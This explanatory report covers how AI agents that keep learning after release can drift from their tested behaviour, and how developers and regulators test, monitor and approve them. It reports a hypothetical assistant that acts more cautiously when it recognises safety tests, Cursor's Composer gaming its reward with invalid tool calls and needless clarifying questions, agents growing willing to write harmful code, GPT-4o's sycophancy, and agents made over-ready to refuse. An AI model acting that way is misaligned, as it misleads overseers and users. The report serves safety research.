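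Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit how much each answer reveals. Their main method, Thresholdout, compares a model's average result on the training data with its average result on a hidden test set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ too much, the developer receives the test result with random noise added. The developer can make a very large number of these comparisons, as long as only a limited number show too large a difference.

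Their second method, SparseValidate, gives exact answers but relies on most of them being unsurprising. A long run of passes with a few failures reveals little about the test set, because there are relatively few such sequences. In the example above, if the developer retired the test set after the third failure, only 20,875 versions could be tested on it. About 12,900 cases would then be enough for 50 updates.

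These savings depend on keeping the test set hidden from the agent as well as the developer. An agent with a memory may recognise test cases it has already handled, so the developer should test a copy and delete it afterwards. Even a well-protected test set becomes outdated if the agent's users change. Noise-based methods such as Thresholdout also need test sets that Feng, Pennello and colleagues consider too large for many applications.

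### When people respond to the agent

Some changes in the environment result from the agent's own behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Retraining on new data may not solve this problem, because the retrained model changes the data again.

Suppose that when the customer-service agent grants no requests to edit an account, 1% of those requests come from impostors. That share rises as the agent grants a larger proportion of requests, reaching 7% if it grants them all. Each month, the agent sets the proportion it grants based on the previous month's share of impostor requests. It grants 75% of requests if that share was 1%, fewer if it was higher, and none once it reaches 4%.

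After a month with no edits, the agent sees that only 1% of requests came from impostors, so it starts granting 75% of requests. Impostors then make up 5.5% of requests, and the agent stops editing accounts the next month. The cycle then repeats. A gate that used the previous month's requests to check that at most 2% of edits went to impostors would approve the agent just before the rate rose to 5.5%.

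If fraudsters responded less strongly, and the share of impostors rose only from 1% to 3%, the swings would shrink and the agent would settle at granting half the requests, with impostors making up 2%. Perdomo and colleagues call such an outcome *performatively stable*, meaning that the model is the best choice for the data it produces, so retraining doesn't change it. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions. If a developer can show that these conditions hold, recent evidence becomes more relevant to the next version, because neither the model nor the people it serves are changing much.

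A stable model isn't necessarily the safest. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the relevant definition of risk,

risk(θ) = average loss of model θ on the data that θ produces.

Retraining minimises the loss on data that the *previous* model produced. It can therefore settle on a stable model that suits its current users and miss one that would attract fewer fraudsters, for example by always asking for identification. The stable model's risk is at least as high as that of the best model under this definition.

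Researchers have since extended the convergence results to several other settings. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a result showing that generative models trained partly on their own output converge if the share of generated data is small enough. All these results require people or data to respond to the model in a sufficiently regular way. To apply them to the customer-service agent, the developer would have to know how strongly fraudsters would react to a policy they haven't yet encountered.

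## What has been found when language-model agents go on learning?

Language-model agents have far more possible actions than the bandits and simulated robots in most experiments so far, and their memory is often ordinary text. Pacchiardi and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the forms of learning already in wide use are learning within a session and learning through stored memory. Fazl Barez, one of their co-authors, had written in Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) that frontier models did not yet learn at scale through weight changes.

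Some companies retrain their models so often that the distinction becomes unclear. Cursor, which makes the Tab model described earlier, also makes a coding agent called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours, trained on users' responses to the previous one. Each version's weights stay fixed while it serves users, but its test results may apply to the product for only a few hours.

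### How a test result goes out of date

Barez imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests, then changes over the next six months:

- Security researchers ask it legitimate questions, and it learns more about how to exploit software flaws.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason. Because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it refuses less and less.
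- It learns to recognise the style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

Safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning changes, so new lessons can overwrite it even without an attacker. A developer can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Pacchiardi and colleagues add that training one habit can change another. For example, when a developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style, the model began to mention goblins more often. This happened in ordinary training, so it shows that such side effects are possible but not how often continual learning would cause them. Run-time monitors can also go out of date, because developers calibrate them on the released model. They may block requests that the agent has since learned to handle, or miss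 kinds of failure that didn't exist at release.

Memory creates a separate problem for testing, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on an online forum. Developers can run a new model through thousands of automated scenarios, but after months of use an agent's memories contain long chains of cause and effect that are hard to invent for a test. The post's writers consider the risk much lower if updates are *bounded*, so that the agent can't move arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, and *legible*, so that people can read what it has learned. They are cautiously optimistic that ordinary pre-release tests will be enough for agents whose learning is text-based and sufficiently bounded.

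### Long simulated runs with tests along the way

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to test the process of learning before release, in what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. It works as follows:

1. Put many copies of the agent through long periods of simulated use, with learning switched on.
2. Write some of the inputs in advance, let simulated users produce others in response to the agent, and let the agent choose some of its own tasks.
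3. After each round, provide feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or the agent's own reflection, and let the agent update.
4. At regular intervals, switch off learning and test the frozen copy, both for what it can do and for what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests.

Unlike replay from a log, a sandbox can respond to actions that no earlier policy took, but its responses are only as realistic as its simulated users. To test the customer-service agent from the worked example, the developer would have to simulate fraudsters and decide how quickly they discover that the agent edits accounts on request.

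As with replay, each whole history counts as one trial for the zero-harm bound, so ruling out a 1% rate of unsafe histories takes 299 histories, all without harm. With 20 tests per history and 500 prompts per test, that would take about three million answers. If a million users each had an agent with its own memory, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 unsafe agents. The bound also assumes that the simulated histories are a fair sample of real ones and that the tests can detect an unsafe snapshot.

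The same runs can provide training data for a monitor that forecasts change. Each training example contains the agent's state at one test, the interactions that followed and the results of a later test. Once an agent is released, the monitor would use its current state and likely next interactions to predict, for example, whether its refusal rate will fall below a limit. The operator could then pause learning before the change happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitor to give reliable estimates of uncertainty and to warn when an agent is becoming harder to predict. They cite a much more limited example, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within its context.

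A sandbox also gives misleading results if the agent behaves differently there. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital interview, Federico Cassano says that Composer can sometimes work out whether its environment is real or simulated, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

### Two obstacles to forecasting

A forecast works only if agents that start out alike and have similar experiences remain alike. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially:

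difference after t steps ≈ initial difference × e^(λt)

The constant λ, called a Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system, so better measurement extends the forecast only a little. If the difference between two agents doubles every ten sessions, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about 100 sessions to the forecast. Weather forecasters face the same limit, although they understand the physics well.

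The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable end states, or attractors. The customer-service agent might settle into refusing most account edits or granting nearly all of them, depending on its early customers. If every simulated history leads to the cautious pattern, the developer never sees the permissive one. Feedback can also make a pattern harder to leave, because customers who like quick edits keep rewarding the agent for making them.

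Pacchiardi and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with known physical and mathematical systems. They call it an empirical question how often AI agents are sensitive to small initial differences or have more than one possible end state. A sandbox can reveal either problem with very little data. If two nearly identical runs diverge exponentially, the agent is sensitive, and if a single run settles somewhere new, the agent has another end state. Ruling the problems out would require knowing every state the agent could reach, including those that no simulation visited.

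For ordinary use, this limit may matter less than it seems. A developer can show that few users will reach a bad end state without proving that the state is impossible. The zero-harm bound does this, and it doesn't assume that the agent changes smoothly. But the bound gives no protection against an attacker who searches for the rare sequence of inputs that leads to the bad state.

Developers could also design agents that are easier to forecast. They could use an update rule that shrinks differences between agents over time. If each update removes 10% of the difference between two agents, about 0.5% remains after 50 updates. Such an agent would also lose most of the effect of anything it learned 50 updates ago, so it would be predictable partly because it forgets. Developers could also stop an agent from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or pause or reverse its learning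 when the monitor can no longer track it.

### Objections to the proposal

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing filters on inputs and outputs are not enough, because they can miss newly learned abilities and habits or catch them too late. Developers already explore what a model might do through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and trial fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that these methods share their aim, but say that current practice ignores the specific experiences a deployed agent will have.

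Evaluation methods from traditional online learning can test a system thoroughly after every learning step. They suit a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not a general-purpose agent that learns separately for each user. Another objection is that thorough testing before release is already impossible, because users build new kinds of agent around released models. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this problem needs more work and see their proposal as part of that work.

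The most serious objection is that every general-purpose learning agent may be chaotic or have several end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede this is possible and say only experiments can settle it, so they want evaluators to start with today's systems. Several research groups have done something similar on a smaller scale.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked on standard programming problems for three rounds and saved summaries of its strategies. It then received requests for harmful code with these summaries in its context. In a workflow experiment, an automatic search revised another coding agent's steps over 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the version that solved the most problems.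 The table shows how both agents responded to harmful requests before learning, after learning, and after the researchers added a safety instruction.

| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After learning | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
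| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent's weights never changed, and its notes were readable text about ordinary programming. An agent can therefore become much less safe even when people can read what it has learned. The new workflow also looked harmless. It made three attempts at each problem and then combined them, but the combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

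In another experiment, which closely resembles the customer-service example, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable through the first five tests, then suddenly became much less safe in the sixth, at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. This was a small test of one agent, so it shows that sudden change is possible but not how common it is.

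Safety declined more gradually in agents that changed their weights. Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps on programming tasks that the models had set themselves, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety drifted downwards throughout. A monitor might be able to extrapolate such a trend, but forecasting the service agent's change would have required recognising the importance of a single refund. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

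Agents can also write tools with security flaws and reuse them in later tasks. In 25 pairs of tasks, eight models could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, where a security flaw would matter. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 24–48% of cases, depending on the model, the tool was already vulnerable when the agent wrote it, so by reusing it the agent carried an ordinary coding error into a more sensitive setting.

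### Harmless experience can still increase risk

Some of the agents in these experiments had learned from feedback that rewarded the wrong behaviour. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. They used seven models and left the weights unchanged. In one set of tests, the agents' memory came from a fixed dataset, and in another, the agents added to their memory as they worked.

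When agents had memories from the fixed dataset, the share of harmful web tasks they carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share rose for all seven models on all three sets of safety tests. When agents updated their own memory in a simulated household, tests every 20 steps showed a sharp early rise, and no model returned to its starting level.

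A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful web tasks before either was added, 38% with the extra instructions, and 51% with memories from its own recent work. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. The memories described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them.

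Part of the increase came from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39% of these changes happened mainly because memory fixed formatting problems that had stopped the agent from completing the task. An agent that fails to cause harm only because of such errors will pass a safety test, but it may become dangerous once it learns to avoid them.

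Zhao and colleagues also added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Memories of carrying out the tasks made the agent less safe, while memories of refusing them largely prevented the rise in harm. But the agent with memories of refusals also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse. Developers would not notice this if they measured only harm.

Learning can also reduce an agent's earlier abilities. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes such losses in agents that change their workflow, skills, weights or memory. Agents that changed their memory lost 2.3% on average, and protecting memories that had proved reliable reduced the loss to 0.7%. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deliberately misleading experience by exposing agents to planted memories, unreliable tool results and biased feedback. The agents became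 substantially less safe, and fixed safety instructions did not protect them enough.

### Separating memory from changing inputs

A rising harm rate after release doesn't prove that learning caused the rise, because the requests may have changed too. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using 1,867 emails in an Enron employee's mailbox, dating from before the energy company collapsed. Violations accumulated as an email assistant with memory worked through the messages, but they also accumulated for an assistant without memory, because the emails had become more sensitive.

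Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the test questions fixed and varied only the amount of memory:

1. Build the agent's memory from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on.
2. Freeze each version and ask it the same 40 questions, without saving them to memory.
3. Ask the same model the same questions with no memory.
4. Attribute a violation to memory only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without it is safe and the unsafe content came from a stored memory.

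This setup is close to the sandbox that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, except that the agent's answers didn't affect what happened next. The main tests compared eight memory designs on simulated records from a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. As memory grew, designs that searched widely through past interactions reached violation rates of about 30–50%. A typical violation might put one patient's details into a reply to another. A design that relied mainly on recent interactions usually stayed at 10–20%.

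Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose harmless questions that had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a trial run, so these rates don't predict how often violations would occur in real use. A random sample of questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with people about 91% of the time, so small differences between designs may not be reliable.

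They also shuffled the order of the interactions. The upward trend remained, although its size changed for some designs and fell sharply for one that organises memories in a tree. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting because it suggests that average risk depends mainly on what is in memory and less on the order of the interactions that produced it. Individual agents could still differ greatly, and the test leaves out the feedback that could increase those differences.

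Al-Tawaha and colleagues separately tested agents with access to files and a command line on 20 routine programming tasks in which the agents might expose passwords. Before each task, the researchers filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and software platform. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, so a result for a model may not hold when the surrounding software changes.

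Unrelated material had more effect here than the extra instructions did in Zhao and colleagues' control. This may be because much of that material concerned configuration files and services, which could make handling passwords seem routine. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also suggest that a larger memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions.

The researchers then trained a monitor to check what an office assistant had retrieved from memory before the assistant answered. The monitor caught 97% of violations in the medical tests and 98% in the university tests. Its published scores imply that only about 54% of its alarms were correct in the medical tests and 40% in the university tests. These shares would probably be lower in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. The monitor predicts whether the next answer will be unsafe, which is easier than forecasting how another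 month of learning will change the agent.

### Cursor's retraining on live use

Companies' own accounts show how some of these problems appear in products. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how Cursor trained Tab to decide when to suggest an edit. In a simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and zero if it suggests nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

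0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by suggesting only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. This is good evidence of a more useful product, but Jain reports no offline test results or measure of harm.

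Composer is Cursor's agent that can edit files and run commands. Cursor runs a set of tests on each new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In live comparisons, code written by the updated agent was 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned two ways to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, and so avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring live use and changed the reward.

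Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because they notice when the agent doesn't help. That is plausible when an agent stops editing code, but less so when its code has a hidden security flaw, which a satisfied user may leave in the project for months.

Frequent updates are also a problem for a statistical update gate. At one version every five hours, Cursor would reach its 1,000th update in about seven months. Under the shrinking error allowances described earlier, showing that this version's harm rate was below 0.1% would take about 16,800 harm-free trials. Cursor instead tests for significant regressions, which is probably a much weaker standard. If that test compares each version only with the previous one, small losses could accumulate.

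### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

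The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have caused the problem. Testing each change separately could not have revealed an effect that appeared only when the changes were combined.

Tests of the whole update didn't prevent the release either. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that offline evaluations missed the sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users rated it well in live comparisons. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over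 time.

The live comparison probably failed for the same reason as the training. If users give higher ratings to flattering answers, a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter, and it also scores better on a test based on users' immediate reactions. Testing with more users would make the result more precise but would not remove this bias. A developer would need a separate measure, such as expert review or a follow-up with users weeks later.

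OpenAI used feedback from earlier users to train the update, then released it as a new version. The update therefore became sycophantic during training before its release, and the failure was in evaluating a fixed version of the model. An agent that updated itself from the same ratings could become sycophantic gradually, with no release to prompt anyone to check for it.

### Running longer without learning

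OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from these failures, improved the model's training for long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

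OpenAI attributes the greater risk to persistence, because a model that keeps working has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Even if the model learns nothing and the risk of each action stays fixed, the cumulative risk rises with the number of actions. A test made up of short tasks would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a long task, even if it measured the risk of each action perfectly.

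The two explanations can be hard to separate in practice because a model's earlier actions remain in its context during a long task and can influence later ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as learning within a session. To tell the explanations apart, a developer could save the context at several points in a long task and give each frozen copy the same test. If all the copies had the same harm rate, the extra risk would come from the number of actions or from the new situations the model encountered. If later copies had higher harm rates, the accumulated context would be changing the model's behaviour.

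## How do regulators approve a system that will change after approval?

Regulators that approve products before sale have the same problem as developers, because they must judge a learning system that will keep changing. They have usually required a new approval for any modification that could affect safety. Under that rule, a product that retrained every month might be under review most of the time.

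The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union now let developers describe some changes in advance. European aviation guidance is stricter and covers only models that stop learning before approval.

### The FDA's change control plan

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a US law of December 2022, the manufacturer can skip this step if the change follows a plan that the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain for devices that use AI. The FDA's August 2025 version, which has the same title, keeps the same three parts:

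- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance that each should achieve.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it. It also sets the pass marks in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and in combination with the others. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why combinations matter, since each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

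The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, selling a device that departs from it is generally illegal. The guidance may also change or be withdrawn. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), the FDA's commissioner planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health, but didn't say which ones.

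In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a device monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their heart rhythm, blood pressure or other signals show that they are becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If a retrained version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases it without asking the FDA again.

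In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't add this ability to the device's approved uses without a new submission, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent one. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep.

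The protocol should also keep test data away from the people developing the model. The FDA asks manufacturers that intend to reuse a test set how they will avoid learning too much about it. When a new version fails a test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. But it may test again if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when, for example, a cable was loose, but it also gives an unsafe version a second chance to pass by luck.

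### Updates without human review

The FDA's guidance also covers devices that change automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". The changes may be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals or patients, and may happen once a year or continuously. The FDA says it will consider plans for such devices but warns they are more complex. It suggests manufacturers define boundaries for automatic updates and discuss their plans with the agency early.

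Testing every automatic update on new patients would rarely be practical. Suppose a version of the intensive-care device detects 90% of unstable patients in its test. About 610 unstable patients are needed to put the one-sided 95% confidence limit within two percentage points of that figure. Daily updates would require that many new unstable patients every day, before any correction for repeated testing.

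Boundaries can reduce this burden if the device changes in a simple way. Suppose the model stays frozen and gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. The device learns only the score at which to sound the alarm, and this threshold must stay between 40 and 60. Any patient who sets off the alarm at a threshold of 60 would also set it off at every lower threshold. The device therefore detects at least as many unstable patients as it would with the threshold fixed at 60, and gives no more false alarms than it would with the threshold fixed at 40.

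Testing the device at each end of the range then covers every version it could reach. The manufacturer doesn't have to predict how the learning rule will behave, but the patients must resemble those in the tests. A neural network that retrains all its weights has no obvious worst version to test, so its manufacturer would probably have to collect changes into occasional updates and test each one.

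### Changes determined in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not ordinary customer service. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it.

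A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn, a change to the system and its performance is not a substantial modification under Article 43(4) if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). That documentation must also describe the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

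The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the initial assessment should have covered these changes. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no separate duty. Article 43(4) doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe the changes. An assessor could check almost nothing in a description such as "accuracy will improve with use". If the provider instead specified which parts could change, by how much and with what minimum performance, the description would define a range of permitted snapshots.

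Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For example, a recruitment system might learn from the performance of the people it helped to hire. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one college, it collects no data on their performance that could correct the mistake. Bandit algorithms have the same problem when they abandon an action after an unlucky start. Accepting some applicants at random would provide the missing data, but might be hard to justify to the applicants who lost a place as a result.

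A 2026 amending law, known as the Omnibus, has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The rule on changes determined in advance therefore has no track record yet.

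The Omnibus also changes the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, bases the definition on the provider's intended purpose for the system. This leaves a practical difficulty for learning systems, because users may come to rely on them for safety in ways the provider never intended.

### Aviation and frozen models

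The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that learn offline and stay frozen once approved. A developer can still use data from flights to train a better model, but the new model doesn't replace the old one while the aircraft is operating. EASA also asks applicants to record operating data so they can check whether the original safety assessment still holds.

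| | Evidence before release | Evidence during use | What the approval or assessment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Tests of the first version, and a plan for making and testing later ones | Tests of each planned change, and monitoring of safety and performance | The first snapshot, a described range of later ones and the procedure for producing them |
| EU AI Act | A conformity assessment that includes changes determined in advance | Monitoring by the provider after release | The first snapshot and a documented range of later ones |
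| EASA's 2024 guidance | Tests and analysis of the frozen model | Operating data to check the safety assessment | One snapshot |

None of the three approves a learning rule regardless of the policies it might produce. The FDA comes closest, because it reviews the retraining method and treats the plan as part of the device. But a retrained version must still pass its tests before release, however good the retraining method is.

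Approving a range is also easier to justify than approving a learning rule, because the developer only has to provide evidence about the range's worst member and have a reliable way to keep the system inside the range. Showing that a learning rule is safe would require evidence about all the histories the system might plausibly encounter.

### Testing while a medical system learns

Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, in *Continual learning in medical devices* (2021), argued for testing medical systems while they learn. The FDA's plan partly does this for devices that manufacturers retrain in batches, since each batch goes through a test. For a device that adapts continuously, the manufacturer would have to rely more on results from actual patients.

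The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes. In its guidance, it asks them to explain how they will track adverse events for each update, notice problems in particular groups of patients and, where applicable, return devices to an earlier version. Tracking each update separately prevents averages across versions from hiding a dangerous one, but it leaves less data for each version, particularly when changes differ between hospitals.

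Treatment makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose 100 patients would become unstable without help, and the intensive-care device raises an alarm for 90 of them. Staff respond and keep 60 of those 90 stable. The hospital then records 40 unstable patients, 30 of whom had set off an alarm. The device's sensitivity appears to be 75% instead of 90%.

The 60 successful alarms also look like false alarms in the records, because those patients never became unstable. If the manufacturer retrained the model on these records, the model could learn not to raise an alarm in the cases where its alarms had worked. More data would not help, because the records from every hospital that acted on the alarms would be misleading in the same way.

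The manufacturer could reduce this problem by asking doctors to judge from the recorded signals whether each alarm was justified, without knowing what happened afterwards. They would make some mistakes, but successful treatment would no longer automatically count against the device. Withholding alarms at random would give a cleaner comparison but would put patients at risk. So testing during learning can add evidence that no earlier dataset contains, but that evidence is not easy to obtain or interpret.

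### Changes nobody foresaw

The main objection to these plans is that they work only for changes someone can foresee. The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. A general-purpose agent may acquire abilities and habits that nobody listed. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent became much more willing to write harmful code after saving notes about ordinary programming problems. A plan stating that the agent would "learn from its completed tasks" would have described how it learned but not this change in its behavior.

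When each user's agent has its own memory, the developer also can't describe every future agent individually. In its guidance, the FDA allows local changes but asks the manufacturer to explain which local conditions justify them.

A plan can set limits on what the agent may do without predicting what it will learn. In the worked example, the plan could allow the customer-service agent to edit accounts in at most 5% of interactions and issue credits in at most 10%. At that example's harm rates, the riskiest permitted mix of actions would cause harm in about 0.235% of interactions, compared with 2% for an agent that always edited accounts. Ordinary software outside the agent could enforce both limits, so they would still hold after the agent's memory or weights changed.

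The calculation assumes that each action keeps its original harm rate. It would underestimate harm if fraudsters learned to target the agent, or if the agent learned to edit accounts mainly for the customers most likely to be impostors. The plan would therefore also need to include monitoring the harm rate and stopping account edits if it rose. Limits on types of action help less for an agent that writes text or code, because two outputs of the same type can have very different effects.

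In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules based on testing a model before release need to be supplemented by other forms of oversight. They warn that a model that keeps learning could become unsafe if users deliberately feed it bad data or if new learning accidentally removes its safety training. They suggest monitoring after release, though they say much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

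They also propose overseeing companies and the complete systems that companies build around models. A regulator could, for example, require a company to have a safety team, clear responsibility for decisions and a way for staff to report problems. These requirements would still apply after an agent learned something unexpected. For agents, they propose access limits and unique identifiers, which would help investigators trace an action to the agent that took it.

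Goemans and colleagues accept that some of these measures may prove infeasible, and that rules for companies can turn into box-ticking and favour large firms that can afford to comply. They still argue that waiting until testing before release has clearly failed would leave regulators unprepared. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover, so their case for broader oversight doesn't simply serve their employer's interest in fewer rules. But they present no evidence that the measures would catch a learning agent's harmful changes in time.

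In August 2026, the FDA (2026) requested comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including agents. Its discussion paper suggests a competency assessment loosely based on how doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It also describes monitoring devices after release in proportion to their risk. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. That could be difficult if another company supplies the model and decides when to change it.

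The paper is open for comment until 19 October 2026 and is not draft policy. Its comparison with doctors fits a learning agent in one respect, since doctors also keep learning after they qualify. But a newly qualified doctor changes slowly and treats a limited number of patients, while a faulty software update can reach every hospital on the same day. A competency assessment would still test the agent at only one point in time, so the regulator would need a separate rule for when the agent had changed enough to need reassessment.

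## What can a safety case claim before release?

A safety case can specify when it needs reassessment by setting a validity boundary, a condition beyond which the case no longer holds. For the customer-service agent in the worked example, the case might lapse after six months, or sooner if the agent gained a new action or the share of impostors rose above a set level.

Every safety case is limited to a particular use. In a set of safety-case sketches, Anthropic says a safety case should ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, although a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

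A developer of a learning agent has four main arguments to choose from. The developer can freeze the agent, let it change only after a test, let it learn freely within a limit on harm, or accept some mistakes and keep training it to make them rare.

### Release a frozen snapshot

The developer switches off learning and claims that the resulting snapshot's risk is below a limit in a stated use. The evidence can be a log that covers the snapshot's actions well, or new trials of the snapshot itself. The developer doesn't have to show anything about how the agent learns. The case lapses when the snapshot, its tools or the people it serves change, so every later version needs a new case.

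The weakest step is usually showing that the tested system is the one people will use. A developer may freeze the weights but leave the memory on. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's language model, which that company may change without notice. The application's owner therefore can't freeze the whole system.

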